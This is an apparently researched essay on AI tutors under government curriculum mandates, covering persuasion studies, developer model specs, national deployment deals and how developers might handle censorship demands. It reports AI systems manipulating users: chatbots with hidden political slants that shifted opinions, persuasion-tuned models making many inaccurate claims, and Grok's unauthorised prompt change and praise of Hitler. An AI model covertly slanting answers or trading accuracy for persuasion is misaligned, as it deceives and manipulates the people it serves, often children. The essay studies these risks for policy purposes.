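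Hostility outside school could explain part of the effect if it was worse in Ohio and Indiana. Mobs attacked German-Americans, and the authorities arrested many as suspected spies. Fouka replies that campaigns against German were about equally intense across most of the Midwest, and that their outcome often depended on the local education commissioner.

Language policies do not always provoke a backlash. According to a summary by SIOE, a society for research on institutions, another study of English-only school laws found that on average they made very little difference to immigrant children's schooling, fluency or army service. Fouka's presentation lists successes, including language policies in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia.

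The effect of an AI tutor's teaching depends largely on whether parents know what it teaches. German-American families could see that the school had dropped their language and could respond by sending their children to Sunday school. Parents are likely to notice if a tutor refuses to discuss their religion, but they are much less likely to notice a slight slant in its history lessons, and so less likely to correct it at home.

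### Ending compulsory religious lessons

Since the 1970s, German states have ended compulsory religious education at different times and let pupils choose an alternative. Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, used three datasets on adults to compare year groups before and after the change within each state. As in the Chinese study, they used states that changed at other times as the comparison.

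People who went to school after the reform were significantly less religious as adults. They prayed and went to church less, and were less likely to be church members. Arold and colleagues also found that these people held more equal views of gender roles, were less likely to marry, had fewer children, were more likely to work and earned more. Ethical and political values did not change.

The last result should reassure people who fear that pupils will lose their morals if a tutor doesn't teach them a religion. But many pupils took ethics lessons instead, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a school taught neither. States may also have dropped the requirement when their young people were already becoming less religious. The comparison removes lasting differences between states and changes common to the whole country, but not a sudden local shift that coincided with the reform.

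This case is the closest to a state replacing a promotion mandate with some choice. A compulsory subject affected how people prayed, married and worked decades later, so a state that requires every AI tutor to promote one outlook may also cause changes nobody planned.

### How well AI persuades adults

AI can change political opinions within minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. Afterwards, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

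A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points, roughly 40% more than a short written message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

- Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%.
- Instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The best instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence.
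- Adapting the arguments to the person added less than one point on average.

In the experiment, tailoring arguments to each person had only a weak effect, which somewhat eases the concern that a tutor could use a child's fears to persuade them. But the models had only a few details about each participant, whereas a tutor could draw on years of conversations.

The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also generally made them less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, which moved people by about 16 points, nearly a third of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since a model allowed to make things up was no more persuasive. Models probably make more false claims when they produce as many facts as they can.

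An AI can change people's beliefs while making accurate claims. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with more than 2,000 Americans who believed in them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and found that almost all were true. An AI tutor that used good evidence to correct a pupil's false belief would be doing much the same.

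Election experiments had more varied results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters less than 2 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. Views on Trump were probably more fixed than views on the candidates elsewhere. Children have had less time to form fixed views, which may make them easier to persuade.

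In all these experiments the chatbot was openly trying to persuade, which a tutor usually isn't. Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to a lesson in another 2025 experiment. About 300 Americans used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar political topics, and some of the chatbots had a hidden left or right slant. People's opinions moved towards the slant, even when it went against their own party. People who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected, which gives some support to teaching AI literacy.

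### What carries over to an AI tutor

Short conversations with adults are a poor model of a childhood with an AI tutor. A pupil may use the tutor several times a week for ten years, think it knows everything, and need to repeat its answers in an exam, all of which could make its influence stronger than in the experiments. But she has teachers, parents and friends who disagree with it, and she may pay little attention to anything beyond her homework.

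The two kinds of evidence can be roughly compared on a 100-point scale, where people's political opinions often have a standard deviation of about 30 points. The Chinese textbooks' effect of 10% to 20% of a standard deviation would then be 3 to 6 points, up to four years after students left school. A chatbot's effect of 10 points shrinks to about 4 within a month. So the effect of one nine-minute conversation after a month could be similar to the effect of a three-year politics course after much longer. Multiplying the conversation's effect by the number of conversations in a school year would be a mistake, because nobody knows whether repeated arguments add up, wear off or start to annoy people.

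The textbook study also measured the combined effect of the book, the teacher and the university entrance exam, which all carried the same message. A Chinese AI tutor would join that system, so its own effect might be small, though it could answer questions that pupils now ask someone else. None of these school reforms tested the effect of a tutor that contradicts the teacher.

A government could learn more about whether an AI tutor changes pupils' beliefs without assigning children to propaganda. If it introduced the tutor in different regions in different years, researchers could compare year groups, as Cantoni and colleagues did, and ask pupils about trust, tolerance and factual knowledge some years later. They would also need a record of what the tutor told pupils each year.

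## What developers have published and what they have agreed with governments

A record of a tutor's answers is easier to judge if you know how the developer wanted it to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should answer, and Google and xAI have published less. Models don't always follow these documents. When OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance.

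### OpenAI's two sets of promises

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values around which the document is now organised: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

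OpenAI also added two defaults that could conflict in a tutor. A model should support people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and it should follow relevant social norms. In a country where adults avoid discussing abortion with teenagers, a tutor that followed local norms would tell a pupil less about it than one designed to help her make up her own mind.

OpenAI's rules about who can alter a model's behaviour have hardly changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the Spec with the previous one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The "red lines", OpenAI's firmest commitments, were unchanged. The October 2025 version is therefore probably still a good guide to the details.

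In that version, OpenAI (2025) makes two sets of promises. The first applies to every use of its models, including by governments. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use them for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". The second applies only to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, mainly ChatGPT. It includes promises to be open about important rules and not to let adapting ChatGPT to a country override the rule on objectivity. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on its models, and organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT, to keep the second set too.

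The promise about the balance of facts doesn't clearly cover the version that pupils use in class, because schools usually buy ChatGPT Edu, an organisation's subscription. OpenAI points out that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. That works for adults, but children under 13 aren't allowed to use ChatGPT, and older pupils may not realise that there is another version to compare.

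Even OpenAI's consumer promise has an exception for legal compliance. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises that each answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also mark anything that a law requires it to add. A pupil who asked about Tiananmen Square in June 1989 under such a law would at least learn that there was something to look up. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the promise has not been tested there.

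The newest version may give local law more weight. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" when it explains its top-ranked rules. The likely purpose is to stop models from helping with crimes, but a government that bans an answer could argue that giving it is a violation.

Some of the examples in the 2025 version translate easily to a classroom:

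- If a user asks for a distance in miles and the business has allowed only metric units, the model should mention that it can't use miles and then help. A tutor whose school had ruled out abortion should likewise tell the pupil that it can't discuss the subject, instead of pretending not to understand.
- If a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the model should say yes and not add a lecture about the nation's failings.
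- If a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write one and mention the millions of deaths.
- If Mike and Maria submit the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem, they should get the same mark. Fairness is a top-ranked rule, so a school can't switch it off.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. On politics, the two companies want similar behaviour from their models. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a mediator or civil servant who serves people of every political persuasion, giving balanced information on contested questions and not volunteering its own opinion.

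This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's example is the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome. This distinction is close to Hand's criterion for what teachers should teach as settled.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a business that builds on the model can change its defaults and restrict the subjects it discusses, but may not turn it against its users. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider whether those in power are acting legitimately, and counts the suppression of dissidents and journalists as a sign that they aren't. A ministry's instruction to deny a massacre would therefore conflict with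 more than one of these rules. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

Google's published approach to its Gemini app dates from 2024. Under it, Gemini should offer several viewpoints on political, religious and moral disputes unless the user asks for a particular one. Companies that build on Gemini write their own instructions for it.

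xAI publishes the system prompts of its own Grok products. It began in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change to the prompt had Grok bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Publication did not prevent the next failure. That July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised and removed some of the instructions it held responsible. The prompts from that summer told Grok to look for sources on all sides of a controversy, to assume that the media are biased, and to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer.

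| Product and date of the rules | Default on contested questions | Can a government deployer change it? | Can it withhold facts? | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers, 2025–26 | Several views, no stance | Tone and language only | Only where a law requires it | Yes, in each answer |
| ChatGPT for organisations, and tutors built on OpenAI's models, 2025–26 | The same | Yes, within the red lines | It can rule out subjects | OpenAI encourages this but doesn't require it |
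| Claude, January 2026 | Balanced information, no volunteered opinions | Yes, unless it harms or deceives users | It can rule out subjects | Yes, but perhaps not the reason |
| Gemini, 2024 | Several views | Yes, in its own instructions | Not covered | Not covered |
| Grok, 2025 | Sources from all sides, then a non-partisan answer | Yes, in its own instructions | Not covered | xAI publishes only its own prompts |

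The consumer version of ChatGPT is the only product covered here whose developer promises that a government can't change the balance of its answers, so a ministry that wanted a slanted history tutor would buy one of the others.

### Rules for minors

Developers' rules for children mostly concern safety. The principles for teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025 have four commitments:

- to put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
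- to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- to treat them neither as children nor as adults
- to set clear expectations

None of the four is about politics or moral teaching. A later update, on 18 August 2026, matters more for lessons. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the assumption in a child's question that the Earth is a few thousand years old.

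On the same day, the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users get it automatically if their stated age is between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that adults placed there by mistake can verify their age to leave, and that the launch covers free and paid personal plans. A pupil might therefore have these protections at home but depend on her school's settings in class.

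The other three companies have different age rules. Anthropic limits its own app to adults but lets other organisations build products for children on Claude if they add safeguards. Google offers Gemini to pupils of all ages through school accounts, with stricter filters for those under 18. However, its 2025 terms barred outside developers from using the Gemini API in apps aimed at minors. xAI sets a minimum age of 13 in its consumer terms and asks users under 18 to get a parent's permission.

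### Agreements with governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments, in May 2025. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) describes a plan to build data centres with partner countries, offer their citizens localised versions of ChatGPT, and promote AI rooted in democratic values. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase. One of the first partners was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies without political parties.

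| Country | Developer | Intended users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | xAI | Over 1 million pupils in more than 5,000 public schools | Announced in December 2025, for completion within two years |
| Estonia | OpenAI | At first, 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and their teachers | Began in the 2025–26 school year; localised version still a pilot in February 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI | 165,000 teachers | Announced in November 2025 |
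| United Arab Emirates | Microsoft | More than 200,000 students and educators | Announced in November 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | OpenAI, with the Emirati company G42 | The general public | Reported to be in development in February 2026 |

El Salvador's programme is the largest, and the only one in the table built around a tutor for every pupil in the state system. xAI and President Nayib Bukele's government promised that Grok would follow the curriculum and adapt to each child's pace. They also promised to develop teaching methods and datasets together. They did not say who would write the tutor's system prompt, whether the ministry could block subjects, or whether anyone independent would test the answers. xAI is suing Colorado on the grounds that a government can't force it to change Grok, but it can still make changes that a customer asks for.

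Two questions from a Salvadoran pupil would show who controls an AI tutor's answers. She might ask what happened at El Mozote, where it is on record that the army killed nearly a thousand villagers in December 1981. She might also ask whether the state of emergency that began in March 2022, under which the government has jailed more than 80,000 people, is justified. The government is a party to that second dispute, and it is also the tutor's customer.

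The end of 2026 is only the halfway point of the schedule. The figures of 5,000 schools and a million pupils are targets for Grok's rollout.

Estonia started with a smaller programme and has explained more about it. The programme, AI Leap, is a joint effort of the state and private companies. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on a version of ChatGPT that answers pupils' questions with further questions instead of solutions. In January 2026 OpenAI counted more than 30,000 Estonian users, but that figure included university students and researchers.

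OpenAI's account of the pilot doesn't include the instructions that fit it to Estonian curricula. Those instructions could matter in history lessons. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russian officials maintain that Estonia joined lawfully. On this point, a tutor that follows the national curriculum also gives the accurate account. But many Estonian pupils speak Russian at home, and a model's answers can change with the language of the question, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese. Someone would therefore need to test the tutor in both Estonian and Russian.

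Kazakhstan's agreement gives teachers access to ChatGPT Edu, with a financial company, Freedom Holding, as a partner. Children will mostly encounter the model's values in worksheets and lesson plans, which a teacher can read and correct first. That makes ChatGPT Edu more like a textbook than a tutor, and its mistakes easier to catch.

Microsoft's agreement in the Emirates covers AI tools and training, and its announcement focused more on skills than on the content of lessons. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI and G42 are adapting a version of ChatGPT to the local dialect, culture and "legal landscape". Emirati law makes it a crime to mock the state or its rulers, so adapting ChatGPT to the law could change many of its answers about politics.

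What a pupil there is told about the changes may depend on which company's brand the product carries. If OpenAI offers it to the public as ChatGPT, OpenAI's promise to mark every legally required omission applies. If G42 offers it under its own brand, G42 becomes a business customer, and OpenAI would only encourage it to mark the omissions.

Running a model inside the country doesn't give a ministry control of the model's values either. Stanford HAI, a research institute, surveyed products that American companies sell as "sovereign" AI and found that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" a government's dependence on the seller. These products give a government more say over where the computers are and who holds the data, but the country's models can also change on a different schedule from those elsewhere. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Terra from its ChatGPT work and coding tools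 on 23 December 2026, but customers whose models run in the Emirates will keep it for now, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Auditors who tested the current model elsewhere would learn little about the one these customers use.

### Khan Academy's tutor

Khan Academy, an American nonprofit that offers free online lessons, launched a tutor called Khanmigo in 2023, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Children get access through a parent or a school. Khanmigo uses questions to guide pupils toward an answer. A separate filter checks for messages about self-harm, violence, hate or sex and alerts the responsible adult if it finds one. That adult can also read the child's past conversations.

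None of the filter's categories is political, so the question about abortion reaches the model, which answers it under Khan Academy's instructions. As a business customer, Khan Academy could tell the model to take a side. Instead, it offers a debate exercise in which the pupil picks a position and Khanmigo argues the opposite one. This gives the pupil the disagreement that a child alone with a tutor usually lacks, but a pupil who only defends her own opinion gets little practice in doubting it.

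Parents can check Khanmigo much more easily than a tutor that gives them no transcripts, but the transcripts also leave a thirteen-year-old no privacy for questions she may not want to ask at home.

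## What a developer can do when mandates conflict

Two governments' demands of an AI tutor conflict only when one requires what the other forbids. Their laws can be very different without creating this problem for the developer. For example, American law allows Holocaust denial and German law punishes it, but a tutor that teaches that the Holocaust happened obeys both.

### When one answer can serve every country

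Adukia and Harrison (2026), in *Separation of Church and State Curricula?*, set out this condition for publishers that sell textbooks in many American states, and it works for tutors too. For a given question, let *R<sub>g</sub>* be the set of things that jurisdiction *g* requires an answer to say, and *B<sub>g</sub>* the set of things it forbids. An answer *A* is lawful in *g* if it includes everything in the first set and nothing in the second:

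*R<sub>g</sub> ⊆ A* and *A ∩ B<sub>g</sub> = ∅*

A developer can give the same answer everywhere only if no jurisdiction forbids anything that another requires:

*(R<sub>1</sub> ∪ R<sub>2</sub> ∪ …) ∩ (B<sub>1</sub> ∪ B<sub>2</sub> ∪ …) = ∅*

This test catches contradictions only if requiring a claim counts as forbidding its denial. If Estonia required a tutor to teach that the Soviet Union occupied it in 1940, and Russia required the official Russian account, each state would then count as forbidding what the other required.

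Rules about balance don't fit into two lists, because what they require depends on what else the tutor says. A Texas teacher doesn't have to raise a controversial issue, but if she does, she has to treat it objectively. For rules like this, the developer has to compare whole answers and look for one that every jurisdiction would accept.

If governments only banned things, a tutor could satisfy them all by saying nothing. A developer that wants one product for the whole world therefore has a reason to make it say less. China's limit on refusals partly prevents this.

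### Three questions in three places

The table applies the test to China, Bavaria and Texas.

| Question | China | Bavaria | Texas | Can one answer serve all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in Beijing in June 1989? | Probably forbids a truthful account | No rule names the event, but lessons must be objective | World history standards have named the student protesters as an example of resistance to oppression | No |
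| Should abortion be legal? | Sets no position | Teachers may not press a view on pupils | Teachers who raise it must be objective | Yes |
| Was slavery wrong? | Official values count against slavery | Human dignity rules out a defence of it | Teachers must present slavery as a betrayal of the country's founding principles | Yes |

China allows abortion, Texas bans nearly all abortions, and Germany treats abortion as unlawful but doesn't punish it in the first twelve weeks if the woman has had counselling. A tutor can report all three laws accurately in one answer and then explain the moral positions, so it doesn't need a separate version for each place.

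All three places also accept the answer that slavery was wrong. It is harder to answer a follow-up question about slavery's place in the American founding. Some historians argue that slavery was part of the founding, not a departure from it, and a 2021 Texas law bars teachers from making that idea part of a course. Neither China nor Bavaria requires a tutor to mention the idea, so there is no conflict under the formal test, and a developer could apply the Texas ban everywhere. A Texas law would then keep a pupil in Munich from learning about a debate among historians.

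Only the question about 1989 produces a real conflict, mostly because of the Chinese rule. Texas offers the protesters as an example, and no Bavarian rule mentions them. Governments rarely pass laws requiring teachers to state facts that nobody nearby is suppressing. The Chinese rule conflicts mainly with a teacher's ordinary duty to answer factual questions truthfully, so a developer that compared only written mandates could miss the worst conflict.

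The clearest conflict between two written laws is in the United States. California's FAIR Education Act of 2011 requires social studies lessons to cover the contributions of gay, bisexual and transgender Americans. Adukia and Harrison found a third-grade California textbook that met this requirement with a section on "California Heroes". A tutor that taught the same section in a Texas school could break that state's ban on third-party lessons about sexual orientation. Two versions, one for each state, would solve the legal problem because each pupil attends school in only one state.

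### What separate versions can't fix

A developer can resolve a conflict between two countries' laws by selling a different version of its tutor in each country. This doesn't help when a law conflicts with the facts. A developer that sells one history tutor in Munich and another in Chengdu can obey both governments, but students in Chengdu still won't learn that soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989.

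Some learners are also under two mandates at once. German schools in Beijing and Shanghai prepare pupils for a German school-leaving exam, but the pupils live under Chinese law. A child who moves from Shenzhen to Munich may keep her old tutoring account, and Chinese rules may still apply to it. Tencent, for example, applies censorship on its messaging app WeChat to accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, wherever the user is.

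A national rule can also conflict with a state rule that covers the same pupil. Courts can sometimes decide which law prevails, but a school may need a tutor years before they do.

One government can forbid companies to obey another. *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards* (Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale) describes a dispute that began in 2012, when the European Union made airlines pay for their carbon emissions and the United States prohibited its airlines from complying. No change to their product could have satisfied both sets of rules, so the airlines had to wait for a government to give way. The EU later limited the scheme to flights within Europe. American purchasing rules so far only let agencies ask what a developer has changed for other governments. If they banned such changes, a developer could face the same kind of conflict.

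A rule meant for one place can also affect users elsewhere. *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested the search suggestions of Microsoft's Bing with about 105,000 names. The largest group of names that Bing suppressed was connected with erotica, and the second largest was names of people who are politically sensitive in China. Bing suppressed some of these names for users in the United States and Canada too. DuckDuckGo, which takes suggestions from Bing, had the same gaps.

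In 2021 Bing also returned no images for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, even to users in the United States. Microsoft blamed human error. Citizen Lab notes that Apple also applied its mainland Chinese filter to product engravings in Hong Kong and Taiwan, although no written law there required it.

A company can switch off filters like these for one country, but values trained into a shared model are harder to confine. If a developer trains a model to pass the Chinese tests and then uses it in a Bavarian tutor, a new system prompt may not undo the training. The developer would need a separately trained model, or at least tests in every language and country to show that the trained values had not carried over.

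### One tutor for the whole world

A single global policy has several advantages. Auditors have only one set of rules to examine, no child gets a worse account of history because of where she lives, and local censorship can't spread from one version to another.

Textbook publishers have tried something similar. Adukia and Harrison compared third- and fifth-grade books approved in Texas and California between 1980 and 2022 and found them surprisingly alike. They attribute this partly to cost, since a large publisher writes a national edition and adapts it for a state only if the extra sales will pay for the work. If adapting is expensive enough, the national edition will contain the "safe union", every topic that at least one state requires and no state bans.

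Their evidence on changes to state standards supports this explanation. After a state revised its standards, its next textbooks used about 16 more of the newly listed words per 1,000 words of text. The other state's books used about 2 more per 1,000, although that state had not changed its standards. The pattern did not appear in science, where the two states' standards had moved apart.

Bans may spread in the same way. A 1991 Texas law requires certain educational materials about HIV to condemn homosexuality. California had no such law, but the researchers found no passages about gay or transgender people in its textbooks before the state made the subject compulsory in 2011. California's own publishers and officials may have been just as reluctant, so this is only weak evidence that Texas was the cause. Adukia told Anderson (2025), in *What Textbooks Teach Us*, that only two pages in all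 261 books discussed the subject, one in a California book and the other in a book from a conservative Christian publisher.

Similar averages can hide important differences. In 2020 Dana Goldstein of the New York Times compared history textbooks for older pupils that the same publishers sold in California and Texas. In one book, the California edition's notes on the Bill of Rights explained that courts have allowed some gun regulations, while the Texas edition had a blank space there.

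The safe union would be a poor rule for a tutor because it includes whatever some government requires and none bans, whether or not it helps a pupil understand the subject. Florida's 2023 history standards, for example, call for lessons on how enslaved people developed skills that sometimes benefited them personally. Many historians objected to the emphasis, but no other jurisdiction seems to ban the statement, so a developer following the rule would add it to every lesson on American slavery worldwide.

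A developer could instead base its global policy on the evidence and withdraw from any jurisdiction where that policy is illegal. That makes sense for facts, but it is too rigid for the rest of the curriculum. A Bavarian pupil needs more Bavarian history than a Texan does, and their schools can reasonably give different weight to religion or national heroes.

The cost of producing separate editions, which kept textbooks alike, also hardly applies to tutors. A publisher has to edit, print and seek approval for another edition, but a deployer can change a system prompt in an afternoon. Without a deliberate common policy, tutors may therefore come to differ more than public-school textbooks do. The Christian publishers' books already differ more because they serve a separate market.

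### A separate tutor for every government

Full localisation treats the tutor as part of each country's school system. Its defenders can point out that schools have always taught different things in different places, and that nobody elected a software company to overrule a ministry. If the company obeyed some governments and refused others, its choices could easily reflect its own politics or its most profitable markets.

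A developer that obeys every government will teach Bavaria's syllabus, but it will also keep its tutor silent about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre if China demands it. To avoid this, the developer can judge each demand by whether complying would make the tutor deceive a child. This doesn't require ranking governments, since the developer should refuse to conceal a massacre for a democratic government as well as an authoritarian one.

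Separate services reduce the risk of leaks. Citizen Lab gives the example of ByteDance, which runs Douyin inside China and TikTok elsewhere, so users of one can't interact with users of the other. Separation badly damages a social network because it cuts people off from one another, but it does much less harm to a tutor, since pupils don't use it to talk to pupils abroad. Developers therefore have little excuse for letting one country's restrictions affect another country's children.

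### Handing control to the deployer

A developer could also supply a general model and let the school or ministry decide which values it teaches. Schools and ministries know their pupils and have to answer to local parents and voters, whereas a developer on another continent is badly placed to settle a dispute between a Bavarian school and its parents.

The deployer may be the government whose demand caused the conflict. Giving it control then amounts to full localisation, except that the developer no longer knows what its model tells children. The companies that Smit and colleagues interviewed complained that it is hard to track what governments do with a product after buying it. This is a fair excuse for a cable manufacturer, but a much weaker one for a developer that runs the model on its own computers, because it can test the tutor regularly and end the service.

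Deployers should still control much of the tutoring, including the syllabus, the reading level and which subjects to leave until pupils are older. The contract can require the deployer to publish its system prompt and let an independent auditor question the tutor. If a ministry rejects those terms, the developer can treat the refusal as evidence about the ministry's other plans.

### A floor with local settings above it

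The most promising compromise is to require accuracy, honesty and equal respect for pupils everywhere, and to allow local settings beyond that minimum. Bavaria could then teach love of the Bavarian homeland and Texas could spend longer on the Constitution, but neither could falsify history.

Some governments will see even this as foreign interference. A company representative told Smit and colleagues that what their firm considered the rule of law might look like imperialism elsewhere. The complaint is weaker if the developer applies the same floor to its own government.

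Competition is a more practical objection. A ministry that dislikes the floor can buy a tutor from a less scrupulous company, and the pupils may end up worse off. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing on a common floor, much as Smit and colleagues recommend that companies oppose a harmful law together. A government could still build its own tutor, but it could no longer use the threat of a foreign rival to press a developer to lower its floor.

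### Refusal, omission and falsehood

If a law forbids an accurate account of June 1989, a tutor could refuse openly, leave out the killings without saying so, or deny them. For a child, being able to tell that something is missing matters more than Kazeev and Phan's distinction between required omissions and required falsehoods.

If the tutor openly refuses to answer, the student learns that there is something to find out, but a pleasant description of the square's monuments leaves her with a false picture even though every sentence is true. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in 2012 that deliberately misleading someone is generally no better than lying. People who disagree often say that a listener who draws a false conclusion from true statements is partly responsible for it, but that defence fails when the listener is ten and the speaker is supposed to be teaching her.

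A false statement still does somewhat more harm than silent omission. If the tutor tells a girl that nobody died, she has a reason to reject the truth when she hears it, and may call a classmate a liar for repeating it. Open refusal is therefore the least bad of the three, and the harm of silent omission is much closer to that of a false statement than to that of refusal.

This doesn't make every omission wrong. A teacher can tell a seven-year-old that soldiers hurt people and leave the details until the child is older, whereas a state's ban still applies as the child grows up. Kazeev and Phan allow an AI system the freedom of an honest doctor, who chooses what to emphasise and when to say it but doesn't invent anything.

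Disclosure is therefore worth fighting for, though it has limits. The notice has to appear in the conversation, because few children will read a transparency report, and it has to name the kind of subject the tutor can't discuss, so that the pupil knows what to ask someone else. In a country that punishes curiosity about banned subjects, a notice could endanger a child if the service records what she asks next. A developer that can't keep those records from the authorities shouldn't encourage her to keep using its product to explore the subject.

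### Whether staying helps learners

Google made this choice twice in China, with opposite results. In 2006 it decided to open a censored search engine, google.cn. Its vice president Elliot Schrage explained the decision to Congress. According to Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, Chinese users couldn't reach the company's uncensored site about 10% of the time, and it was often painfully slow because Chinese networks filtered the traffic. His argument for entering went roughly like this:

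1. Chinese users were already turning to local search engines, which might care less about access to information.
2. A fast local service would give them more information overall, since censorship would affect fewer than 2% of searches.
3. Google would tell users when it had removed results, and its unfiltered site would stay open.
4. The censored service would therefore do more good than staying out.

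Schrage also gave the strongest opposing argument, that Google shouldn't actively help limit what people can find. He called the company's decision reasonable but admitted that it might not turn out to be the best one. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* reported that the notices told users results had been censored but gave no further details.

In January 2010 Google announced that it had suffered a cyberattack from China and found signs that outsiders had been reading the email of human rights activists. In March it stopped censoring and sent Chinese users to its Hong Kong site. Google (2010) said the Chinese government had made clear that self-censorship was a "non-negotiable legal requirement". PBS's *Google Stops Redirect for Chinese Users* (2010) reports that by June officials had called the automatic redirect unacceptable, and Google dropped it to try to keep its licence. Users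 in mainland China then lost access to some of the company's main services.

Google's withdrawal from mainland China seems to have hurt research there. *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* compared economists in mainland China with those in Hong Kong and Taiwan, before and after the withdrawal. The mainland economists' output in English-language journals fell by about 28% relative to the others, and citations to their work fell by about 30%. Those who worked with foreign co-authors lost only about 20% of their output, perhaps because colleagues abroad could tell them about new research. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* found a lasting drop in innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge.

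These studies support Schrage's claim that a censored service can still be valuable. But they measure only what people lost when they could no longer find foreign research easily, not the harm to someone who searched for June 1989 and believed the filtered results, so they can't show which effect was larger.

The case for staying is weaker for an AI tutor than for a search engine, for two reasons. A censored search engine leaves out a link, but a tutor writes the answer itself and may have to present the official account as true. Pupils in China also already have capable domestic chatbots, such as Doubao, to help with algebra. A foreign tutor would have to be clearly better than these for pupils to lose much without it.

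The balance depends mostly on the subject. A mathematics tutor could help a child every day and rarely get a political question, while a history tutor would get them constantly. Chinese rules also let a specialised model decline questions outside its subject. A developer could therefore offer a mathematics tutor in China but not a history tutor, and tell schools why.

Even a mathematics tutor holds records of children's conversations, and Chinese rules require providers to monitor what users type. When Google entered China, it kept its email and blogging services outside the country to protect users' data. A developer that couldn't protect pupils similarly would have a good reason to stay out of China altogether.

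### What the UN principles ask of companies

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the best-known international standard on this problem, though they don't legally bind companies. Under *Guiding Principle 23* (Global NAPs), companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. Where the law conflicts with human rights, they should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights as far as circumstances allow, and be able to demonstrate their efforts.

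The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has similar guidelines that put domestic law first. It asks companies to follow them as fully as they can without breaking that law. Under these guidelines, the developer of a tutor in China would press for an open refusal but give way if the authorities insisted on silence.

Smit and colleagues interviewed companies about what they do in practice. The companies described refusing part of a demand, passing the decision to senior managers, challenging the law in court, delaying, openly declining to comply, and leaving. The researchers also recommend reading a harmful law as narrowly as possible. Passing the decision to senior managers would be especially useful for an AI tutor's developer, because a local sales team that needs a ministry's contract shouldn't decide what children learn about a massacre.

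Some of the companies had trouble even finding the law. Officials in certain countries wouldn't let local staff send regulations to their firm's lawyers abroad, and some royal decrees were impossible to find. A developer that receives an unwritten order to block a subject has the same problem, and can reasonably refuse to act until someone puts the order in writing.

Human rights law doesn't always give a clear answer either. China has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects a child's freedom to seek and receive information. But the convention allows legal restrictions that are necessary for national security or public order, and a government that censors history will say its restrictions qualify. The Guiding Principles therefore call for a developer to try to respect human rights and record its efforts, but they don't specify how badly those efforts must fail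 before the developer should leave.

### A proposed order of questions

The following list of questions is a proposed way to fill that gap. A developer could ask them about any mandate, in order, and stop at the first one that leads to an acceptable way to comply.

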